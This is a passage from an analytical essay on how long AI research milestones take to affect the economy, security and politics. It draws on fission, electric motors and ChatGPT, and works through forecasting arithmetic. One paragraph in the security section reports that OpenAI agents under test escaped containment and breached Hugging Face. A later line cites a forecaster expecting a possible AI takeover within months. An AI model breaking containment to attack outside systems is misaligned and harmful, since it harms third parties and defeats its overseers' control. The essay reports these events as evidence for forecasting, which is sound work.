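| GPT-3 | By May 2020 | May 2020 | Mass use of ChatGPT, built on a successor, early 2023 | About 2 years 8 months | Divided; OpenAI's chief executive called the hype excessive |
| ChatGPT | Early 2022 (underlying model) | November 2022 | Mass use, January 2023 | About a year | OpenAI presented it as a research preview and did not expect a sensation |
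| AlphaFold 2 | By August 2020 | November 2020 | Routine use by biologists, from July 2021; apparently no approved drug yet | About a year for research, over 6 years for drugs | Biologists hailed it, but drug developers warned that a protein's shape is only a start |
| Olympiad gold medal | July 2025 | July 2025 | None clear so far | Over a year | Christiano had given it an 8% chance by 2025, Yudkowsky at least 16% |
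| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026 | April 2026 | Software makers repairing flaws that it found, spring 2026 | Weeks | Anthropic feared misuse and restricted access |

ImageNet was a contest in which programs identified the objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game go, beat the European champion in October 2015. DeepMind did not announce the result for more than three months. GPT-3 was an OpenAI language model. The olympiad is a yearly mathematics competition for the world's best school pupils.

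The size of a technical advance is a poor guide to how soon it will affect the public. ChatGPT was a modest step, since OpenAI already sold access to similar models. But anyone could use it for free, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. AlphaFold 2 was a much larger scientific advance, yet any drug it helps discover still has to go through years of human trials.

### What physicists expected of fission

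Fission is the best-documented case in the table. Just before Christmas 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split in two when struck by neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus. According to Gosling (2010) in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, each split released energy and, as physicists soon learned, more neutrons. Those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which could run a power station or cause a huge explosion.

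The physicist Leo Szilard had described this milestone in advance. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report in *Nuclear Fission* that he filed a patent covering a neutron chain reaction in 1934, although he didn't know which element could sustain one. In the last days of 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent, because the latest element he had tried had failed. Hahn and Strassmann had made their discovery only days earlier. A month later, Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

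Other experts disagreed about what would follow. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the laboratory that built the bomb, first "proved" that fission was impossible. He changed his mind within hours of seeing the evidence and was soon talking about explosives. In April 1939 Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, concluded that building a bomb was out of reach because "it would take the entire efforts of a country". Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, also thought it couldn't be done. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists generally considered the applications too distant to examine carefully.

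Bohr was right that a bomb would be enormously expensive, since the American project eventually cost $2 billion, but he wrongly assumed that no country would pay for it. Physicists had also thought a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, until Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in spring 1940 that a few kilograms would do. An expert who calls something impossible may mean that it breaks a law of nature, that it costs too much, or that nobody has worked out how much it would take. The last two obstacles can disappear quickly.

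*Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American account published in 1945, records that in summer 1940 scientists still did not know whether a chain reaction could work. An eyewitness note reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the Chicago experiment that proved it could, on 2 December 1942. A government that waited for this proof before acting would have lost 48 of the 80 months between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

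The lead time also depended on who took up the discovery. On 22 April 1939, a French team reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Four days later, a British minister asked colleagues to secure Belgium's uranium, and within a week German officials had decided to acquire all the uranium in Germany. The Americans, Soviets and Germans all started from the same published physics, but the Americans had a bomb in 1945, the Soviets tested their first in 1949, and Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning. An AI milestone like fission could therefore have a short lead time at a company with plenty of money and chips, and a much longer one elsewhere.

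### How often famous milestones were false alarms

Several achievements that people had named in advance as decisive signs of machine intelligence did not lead to rapid change. Chess and the popular form of the Turing test were followed by go, which researchers had treated as the next great test after chess because it has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo's victories changed how professionals play go and may have influenced Chinese policy, but they had no visible effect on output or employment in the following years.

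The gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad may turn out to be a fourth false alarm. Christiano and Yudkowsky had chosen it as a test of their disagreement about how suddenly AI would advance, and both thought it unlikely by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score that July. The wider world has not changed much as a result, but a little over a year is too short to call it a false alarm, since GPT-3 would also have looked like one in 2021, a year after its release.

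None of the three older signs brought rapid change, but that is weak evidence about the next one. Even if the three were a random sample, and 63% of all such signs brought rapid change, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the three did.

They are not a random sample, and neither is the table. People choose such lists in hindsight, and they remember milestones that had important effects or became famous disappointments. GPT-3 is in the table mainly because ChatGPT came later. Many other results that seemed important at the time have been forgotten, so the table probably makes milestones look more consequential than they usually are.

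One way to reduce this bias is to follow a single field from its beginnings and count its alarms. Atomic energy had at least three before fission:

- In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world.
- In 1919 Ernest Rutherford published experiments in which he had broken up nitrogen nuclei, and speculation about harnessing the atom grew.
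- In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a machine. One newspaper story foresaw the end of "irksome manual labour", although the machine used far more energy than the reactions released.

In 1933 Rutherford, tired of such claims, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "talking moonshine". He was right about those means, but Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission five years later. On this count, one alarm in four was real, and someone who had learned from the first three to ignore the subject would have missed fission.

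Unlike the discoveries behind the earlier alarms, fission offered a possible way for one reaction to set off the next, and physicists could check for it. John Dunning, who helped confirm the discovery at Columbia University, wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that if fission released neutrons, the reaction might keep itself going. Laboratories had evidence of those neutrons by March.

The same question helps to sort AI milestones. AlphaGo's skill at go did little to help anyone build the next AI system. Automated AI research could plausibly help, though in 2026 the effect was probably too weak to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. It is therefore a better candidate for a real alarm than go was, though it may not be one.

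Besides false alarms, the record includes some large effects that arrived with hardly any warning. Few people had named a chat window as a milestone to watch, yet ChatGPT reached the public faster than almost any milestone people had named. A forecaster who set a threshold high enough to exclude go and chess would have excluded ChatGPT too.

### Why economic effects take longer

The electric motor is the standard example of a slow economic effect. David (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. The motors' share passed half around 1919 and reached about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a motor was first used in a factory. Devine (1983) nevertheless calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition of the period.

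Productivity took almost as long to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that American factories' output from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

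The delay came largely from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafts and left everything else in place. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order materials moved, and alter one department without stopping the others.

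A firm usually needed a new factory to get these gains, and replacing an old one that still worked wasn't profitable. Replacement became more worthwhile when electricity got cheaper after about 1914 and investment boomed in the 1920s. Wages also rose by 50–70% relative to other prices in about ten years, as mass immigration from Europe ended, and firms became more selective about whom they hired. David and Wright credit the surge to both the motor and the changes in the labour market. The motor's own lead time is hard to estimate because the surge might have been smaller or later if wages hadn't risen.

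David (2000) applies the same reasoning to computers in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. The changes that must accompany such a technology typically take decades, and some early investment goes into ideas that fail. Official statistics can also miss part of the benefit because new kinds of goods are hard to value. American productivity growth slumped after the mid-1960s while computers were spreading, and labour productivity began to pick up only in the late 1990s.

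David says that during such a transition, enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles immediately ahead, which he compares to long-sightedness. When their early predictions fail, he says, other people dismiss the technology as hype. People could make both mistakes about AI research milestones.

AI should spread faster than electric motors did because firms already have computers and internet connections, and can rent a model without building anything. Unlike a motor, an AI system might also help a firm reorganise, for example by rewriting the old software that keeps it from changing its procedures. But AI can't easily retrain a workforce, amend a contract or persuade a regulator, so there will probably still be a delay, though a shorter one than for electricity.

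### What firms and statistics show so far

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), a software developer averages the six most recent surveys, up to early October. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, 21–24% said yes.

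Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Bureau has changed its question. In September 2025, when it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", only about 12% of the largest firms reported doing so. In November it changed the question to cover any business function. Joining the two series would suggest that use more than tripled in about a year, but the new wording probably accounts for much of the increase. The question changed again on 19 October 2026. Following a presidential order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. If the next figures move sharply, it may be partly because the new term confused some respondents.

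A firm can answer yes to the Census question if it has used AI just once in two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms were using AI, but the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten had seen no effect on jobs or productivity so far. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.

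Goldman Sachs found a similar gap between using AI and reorganising around it. In August it surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added some. These owners aren't representative of all small firms, but most of them seem to have added AI to their existing operations without reorganising around it.

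National productivity figures don't yet show a clear effect either. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But the period of faster growth began almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth over the latest year was no higher than the average for that period.

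Growth looked much better in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but a single quarter is weak evidence. The Bureau revised its figure for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, and that 0.7-point revision is larger than the gain the executives expect from AI in a whole year.

A modest effect could therefore exist for a long time before anyone could confirm it. Suppose AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points, and that growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one point. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 1/√*n* points, so it would take 16 years for the extra growth to be twice the standard error. If AI added two points a year, one year would be enough. Today's figures are therefore much better evidence against a dramatic effect than against a moderate one.

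### Why security effects can come first

A harmful use of a new capability may need only one actor with the capability, a target and a way to reach it, rather than thousands of firms reorganising. The discovery of fission, for example, led to a bomb in less than seven years, while the first full-scale nuclear power station, at Calder Hall in England, opened in 1956, almost eighteen years after the discovery. Szilard had guessed this order within weeks of hearing the news. He doubted that nuclear power would pay but thought bombs were possible.

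Much of the time needed to develop the atomic bomb was spent building the factories that produced its material. An AI system that can break into computers needs no such factory. After training it, a company can run many copies on chips it already owns, and the targets are already connected to the internet.

Claude Mythos Preview affected security within weeks. Anthropic judged the model so good at finding software flaws that in April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations, including makers of widely used software. The aim was to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The first effect was therefore defensive, and Anthropic partly chose its timing. We can't infer from this case how long it takes for an attacker to get an equally capable model, because that depends on rival developers, theft and how well the restrictions hold.

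In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was still testing the model behind them. The test supplied the capability and computing power, and a containment failure gave the agents a route to a target. The effect came before release, so the lead time measured from release was negative. The time between the model first having the necessary skill and the breach is unknown but was probably short.

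These two cases may not be typical. Both come from the same year and concern cybersecurity, and people notice a breach more readily than the many tests that end without one. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, and a much larger attack might need abilities or access that the agents didn't have. Still, someone responsible for computer security can't count on a public announcement before the effects arrive.

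### How soon governments respond

Political effects follow a different pattern, because governments usually take an interest in a discovery long before they commit substantial resources to it. In March 1939, less than two months after news of fission reached America, the physicist Enrico Fermi briefed US naval officers on it, and the Navy offered $1,500 for research. President Roosevelt approved government work on uranium that October. The first substantial grant, in early 1940, was $6,000. Badash and colleagues consider this a large sum for the time, but it was a tiny fraction of the bomb's eventual cost.

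ChatGPT had a comparable effect on officials. Italy's data-protection authority restricted it four months after its release, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety after 11 months. ChatGPT also helped shape the European Union's binding obligations for makers of general-purpose AI models, but these did not begin to apply until August 2025, 32 months after the release.

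Governments reacted to things they could see or that frightened them, such as a popular product or a weapon in the hands of an enemy. A research result that nobody outside the company can use is neither visible to them nor frightening. Governments may therefore act quickly if an internal AI research milestone leads to a security incident. If it leads only to better internal models, they may do little until those models reach the public.

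### Separate ranges for each kind of effect

These ranges are judgements based on the cases above. Each gives the time from the internal result to the public effect, and is meant to cover about four in five of the milestones that eventually have that effect. False alarms have no lead time because no effect follows.

| Effect | Plausible lead time | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: a clear change in national productivity or employment | 3 to 20 years | AI may do some of the reorganising itself |
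| Security: a serious cyber incident, or an urgent change in defences | From before release to 2 years | Very few cases, all recent |
| Security: a weapon that needs special materials or factories | 3 to 10 years | One main case, in wartime |
| Political: high-level attention | Days to a year | Depends on a visible event |
| Political: binding rules in force | 18 months to 5 years | Depends on the country and the type of rule |

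The economic range is wide because its two ends rest on different evidence. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, its effect on national productivity is still unclear, so a delay of under three years would break with experience. The upper end is shorter than the 35 years between the first factory motor and the productivity surge, because AI needs less new equipment. An occupation or industry could change much sooner than the national figures, especially if its work is already digital.

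The lower end of the range for cyber security is fairly certain, since an effect has already occurred before release. The upper end is a guess, because companies may keep a dangerous capability contained for longer than two years, or rivals may match it within months. The range for physical weapons is even less certain, because war sped up the American bomb project, while today's controls on materials could slow a similar one.

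The range for political attention is more reliable than the one for rules, as both fission and ChatGPT got officials' attention within months. The timing of rules varies much more. A president can change the wording of a national survey within weeks, as the Census case shows, but a law that binds AI companies has to pass a legislature and then be enforced.

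## Revising a forecast and choosing a response

Lead time is useful to an official only if the effect happens. The official also has to judge how much a milestone raises the probability of that effect, and whether the increase justifies spending money or changing a plan.

### From a milestone to a probability

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will have large consequences within three years. The official would have given a certain research milestone an 80% chance of happening by now if AI will have those consequences in that time, and a 30% chance if it won't.

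We can picture these beliefs as 1,000 possible futures. AI has large consequences in 200 of them, and the milestone has happened in 160 of those. It has also happened in 240 of the other 800. An official who learns that the milestone has happened must be in one of these 400 futures. AI has large consequences in 160 of the 400, so the official's probability of large consequences rises from 20% to 40%.

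Usually the official knows only that a company has reported the milestone. Suppose the company would report it with 90% probability if it is real and 30% if it isn't, perhaps because the company defines the milestone generously. The company would then report it in 156 of the 200 futures with large consequences and in 384 of the other 800. The report raises the probability of large consequences to 156 / 540, or about 29%. That increase is less than half of what would be justified if the official knew the milestone was real.

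| What the official learns | Probability of large consequences |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The milestone has happened | 40% |
| The milestone has not happened | 7% |
| The company has reported it | 29% |
| The company has not reported it | 10% |

People tend to notice announcements and overlook their absence. An official who raises the forecast after every report, but never lowers it when an expected report doesn't appear, will grow more alarmed whatever happens.

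The 80% and the 30% have to be estimated, and the revised forecast depends heavily on them. If the milestone had a 60% chance of happening even without large consequences, seeing it would raise the forecast only to 25%. It helps to write these numbers down before learning whether the milestone has been reached, because afterwards almost any milestone can seem inevitable or astonishing.

A second report should change the forecast only if it contains new information. If the company repeats its claim using the same measurements, the forecast should stay at 29%. An official who mistook the repetition for a second, independent report would raise it to about 35%. Confirmation by outside reviewers would raise the forecast to 38% if they would confirm 90% of real milestones and only 10% of false ones.

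### Why an early milestone counts for more

The 40% figure applies to an official who knows that the milestone has happened but not when. The date is further evidence. Suppose the milestone arrived in the first half of the year in 100 of the 160 futures where it was followed by large consequences, and in the second half in the other 60. Suppose also that it arrived in the first half in 80 of the 240 futures where it was not, and in the second half in the other 160.

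If the milestone came in the first half, the probability of large consequences is 100 / 180, or about 56%. If it came in the second half, when even people who expected slow progress thought it fairly likely, the probability is 60 / 220, or about 27%. The early arrival raises the forecast by 36 points and the later one by seven, even though the system is equally capable in both cases.

OpenAI's research intern arrived on the company's schedule. People who had trusted that schedule had little reason to revise their forecasts in September 2026, while people who had thought it was marketing had more reason to. Two people who agreed about what the intern could do could therefore be justified in revising their forecasts by different amounts after the announcement.

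### Asking forecasters in advance

For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed three superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named reasonably likely events that would considerably change that probability.

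The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers then ranked the questions by value of information, a measure of how much a forecaster expects to revise a belief after learning the answer.

The measure depends on how likely the event is. The official's milestone had a 40% chance of raising the forecast by 20 points and a 60% chance of lowering it by about 13, so the average movement is 16 points. An event that happens in 5% of the futures with large consequences and in none of the others would raise the forecast to 100%, but it has only a 1% chance of happening, so the average movement is just 1.6 points.

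McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, their own were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, against 0.27% for a well-known bet on the Turing test and 0.14% for a question about machines matching human intelligence. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technology behind today's AI models, came third at 1.68%, so these forecasters saw some value in economic evidence.

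Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about actual harm, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and about whether AI systems had the goals their developers intended. The evidence that would convince superforecasters may therefore come too late to prevent the harm. But only eight people rated most of the questions, and they were predicting how they would revise their own beliefs. Nobody can check those predictions until the events happen or fail to happen.

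A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute is more relevant to internal milestones. It asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective computing power growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones.

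| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' median but hardly moved the experts'. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. Their answers show in advance how little a milestone changes a forecast when it arrives on schedule. The experts said they would be more impressed if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

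The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but didn't close the gap. Many experts took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

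A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of an acceleration separately from the chance that an acceleration causes large consequences. If a milestone makes an acceleration ten percentage points more likely, and an acceleration would raise the risk of disaster by 40 points, the milestone raises that risk by four points. If an acceleration would raise the risk by only two points, the milestone raises it by 0.2 points. Two forecasters could agree about everything that happens inside the laboratory and still disagree twentyfold about how much the milestone raises the risk of disaster.

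METR warns that some of its medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by a factor of hundreds or more. The experts were also a small, unrepresentative group, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

### Different models of the same research

People can also disagree about a milestone because they have different ideas of how AI research works. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four models that could explain what happens as AI takes over more of the work:

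- **Explosion.** AI multiplies researchers' productivity by ever larger amounts, and faster progress soon removes any bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more research, but each round of work yields too little to keep progress accelerating, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, but the tasks it can't do hold back the whole project. The name comes from a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a system.
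- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs something new that only people can do.

All four models are compatible with AI writing most of a company's code. If someone thinks that milestone is 90% likely under both the explosion model and Amdahl's law, reaching it gives them no reason to favor one over the other.

Toner and colleagues found that both optimists and sceptics about rapid progress could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed them. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, because coding may be unusually easy to specify and check.

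Evidence could still settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting a research strategy. If people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, that favours the expanding pie. If AI learns each new kind of work faster than the last, that favours an explosion. The most informative results may come last, since there may be little sign that AI can set a research strategy until shortly before it can do everything.

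The workshop participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would transfer to other work. Some thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research could do many other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, to succeed in each new field. An official can look for evidence by checking whether each new model needs fewer examples than the last to learn an unfamiliar job.

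### How forecasts moved in November 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But when METR assessed Anthropic, it put the company's overall pace at 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

The largest published revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its members had already revised their forecasts several times. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August, the group said its timelines had shortened only slightly.

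Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then moved them much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). They estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before, which matches the old pace plus 80% of METR's increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

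For one forecast, they ran their model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November. In the median of these runs, the superhuman researcher arrived in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because runs that met both conditions implied slower growth than most of the others. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

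Keeping only the runs that match a measurement is a reasonable way to revise a forecast, but it works badly if the measurement is wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 times. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times, and METR had a 60% chance of finding such a speed-up if it was real and a 10% chance of finding one if it wasn't. The finding would raise that person's estimate from 4% to 20%, which still leaves the speed-up unlikely. Staff reports and Anthropic's own figures could raise the estimate further, to the extent that they are independent evidence.

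A result this unlikely under a model is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. Until they do, the few remaining runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons, which would make those runs' predictions for 2027 unreliable.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He revised his forecast only slightly after METR's assessment because he had already believed what the companies said about their internal progress. About six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. For someone who had accepted that figure, the main news was that an outside group had found something similar.

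The origin of METR's review supports this view a little. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, McCandlish says Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company that expects to speed up and invites reviewers to measure its pace is more likely than most to produce evidence of acceleration. Anyone who knew about the invitation could have begun revising their forecast before the results.

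Cotra, another experienced forecaster, called the assessment the most important AI risk news in the last couple of years, well ahead of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she had already decided in February that her January software forecasts were much too conservative. Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that the world would get years of economic warning, now thought an AI takeover could come within six to twelve months and called for a pause, according to Zvi.

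Naam reached the opposite conclusion because he thinks agents' performance on real work contradicts forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about which data deserve more weight. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that both could be describing real progress. It estimates that, compared with METR's standard tests, AI's time horizon is about twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The author had expected the first gap to be only about fourfold, and revised their forecast towards faster progress as a result.

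The people who publish their revisions are not a random sample. Many of them know each other, and someone whose views haven't changed has less reason to write about it. A forecasting platform's readings just before and after the assessment would better show how typical forecasters reacted, provided the question and its wording stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys of experts, but that asking about the same event in different ways can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

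The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) understated the November revision by reporting that the AI Futures Project moved its timeline forward by five months. The five-month figure was Lifland and colleagues' estimate of how far the current acceleration was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years, from around 2030 to 2027.

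### What interest rates and share prices can show

Investors' beliefs could show up in market prices, where people lose money if they are wrong. Interest rates are one possible test. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so either belief should push up inflation-adjusted interest rates.

In a common economic model, the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *γg*, where *ρ* measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, *g* is expected growth, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%. If investors came to believe there was a 5% chance that growth in some future year would be 20% instead of 2%, the rate for that year should rise by about 0.8 percentage points.

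A rise of that size would be visible, but inflation expectations, government borrowing or heavy investment in data centres could also cause it. A lack of movement would show only that few large investors had changed their minds, and the rest may not have read METR's assessment or may have misunderstood it. Traders who expect a catastrophe also have trouble profiting from it, because they would have to borrow and spend a lot of money before it happened.

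Share prices are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above their offer price, according to The Business Times. But METR had published its assessment two weeks earlier, so the offer price could already have reflected it. According to the same article, even an investor who fears a catastrophe might buy the shares, because they may do well if the fear is wrong and the money won't matter if it is right.

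The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, notes that the shares were joining major stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. The rise is some evidence that investors didn't consider the delay very costly, but it is almost no evidence of how likely they think an intelligence explosion is.

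### When a changed forecast should change a plan

A simple rule for acting on a forecast is to take a measure if the probability of the loss, multiplied by the amount of loss the measure would prevent, is greater than the measure's cost. If a measure costs $10 million and would prevent a $40 million loss, it is worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds 10 / 40, or 25%.

Here are three measures that the official drafting the labour programme might consider, with invented figures:

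| Measure | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an emergency retraining plan | $0.2 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Reserve trainers and funding | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |
| Redirect most of the programme now | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |

At the original forecast of 20%, only the plan is worthwhile. Once the company's report raises the forecast to 29%, the official should also reserve trainers and funding. If the official were certain that the milestone was real, the forecast would rise to 40%, but that would still not justify redirecting the programme.

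A milestone therefore changes a decision only if it moves the forecast across the threshold for some action. The official should have drafted the emergency plan before hearing any news. Toner and colleagues recommend several measures that, like that plan, make sense across a wide range of forecasts, such as strengthening defences against cyber attacks and preparing for upheaval in the labour market.

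The rule counts only the preventable part of the loss because a large danger isn't by itself a reason to take a particular measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether their action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the chance of large job losses would differ with and without a retraining scheme.

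#### False alarms and late ones

At 29%, reserving the trainers is worth doing even though it will prove unnecessary about seven times in ten. The official breaks even at the 25% threshold, where there are three false alarms for every real one, because four responses cost $40 million and the one that was needed saves $40 million.

False alarms can also damage the official's credibility, because employers who have retrained staff for a crisis that never came may ignore the next request. If that damage is worth $5 million per false alarm, the expected cost of the measure at 29% rises from $10 million to about $13.6 million. The expected saving is only $11.6 million, so the official should hold off. At 40%, the measure is worth taking, because the expected saving is $16 million and the expected cost is $13 million.

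The official could also wait for an outside review. With only the company's report as evidence, the milestone has a two-in-three chance of being real. Leaving credibility aside, reserving the trainers at once has an expected net benefit of about $1.6 million. A completely reliable review would let the official spend the money only if the milestone were real, which would raise that figure to $4 million.

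But part of the loss can become unavoidable during the wait. If a response after the review could prevent only $30 million of the $40 million loss, the expected benefit of waiting falls to about $1.3 million, and it is better to act at once. The official should wait only if the delay would make less than about 23% of the preventable loss unavoidable. A labour official with a lead time of several years can usually wait three months for a review, but an official protecting computer networks might face the damage before the review is finished.

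Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend timing each response according to the evidence most relevant to it. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI capabilities change sharply in the late 2020s.

The cost-loss rule is less helpful when the possible loss is permanent or includes many deaths. People disagree about how to compare such losses with ordinary costs, and a tiny change in an uncertain probability can reverse the answer. Two officials with the same forecast may reasonably choose differently because they have different values or powers to act. Zvi's advice avoids some of this difficulty. He thinks a plan is inadequate if it fails either when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or when it takes longer.

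### Commitments that apply in advance

Companies make if-then commitments to settle the decision before the milestone arrives, while they have less reason to argue about the answer. In a prominent test of this approach, Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, that it had met the threshold in its July policy for a doubled pace of progress.

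In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, Zinner (2026) quotes Anthropic as making this judgement "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

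Anthropic's declaration is stronger evidence than METR's estimate alone, because the company knows what METR had to leave out and could lose money by alarming investors. But both rely on much of the same internal data, so they aren't fully independent. The declaration also rests partly on expectations, so someone who already shared them shouldn't treat it as news of a further acceleration.

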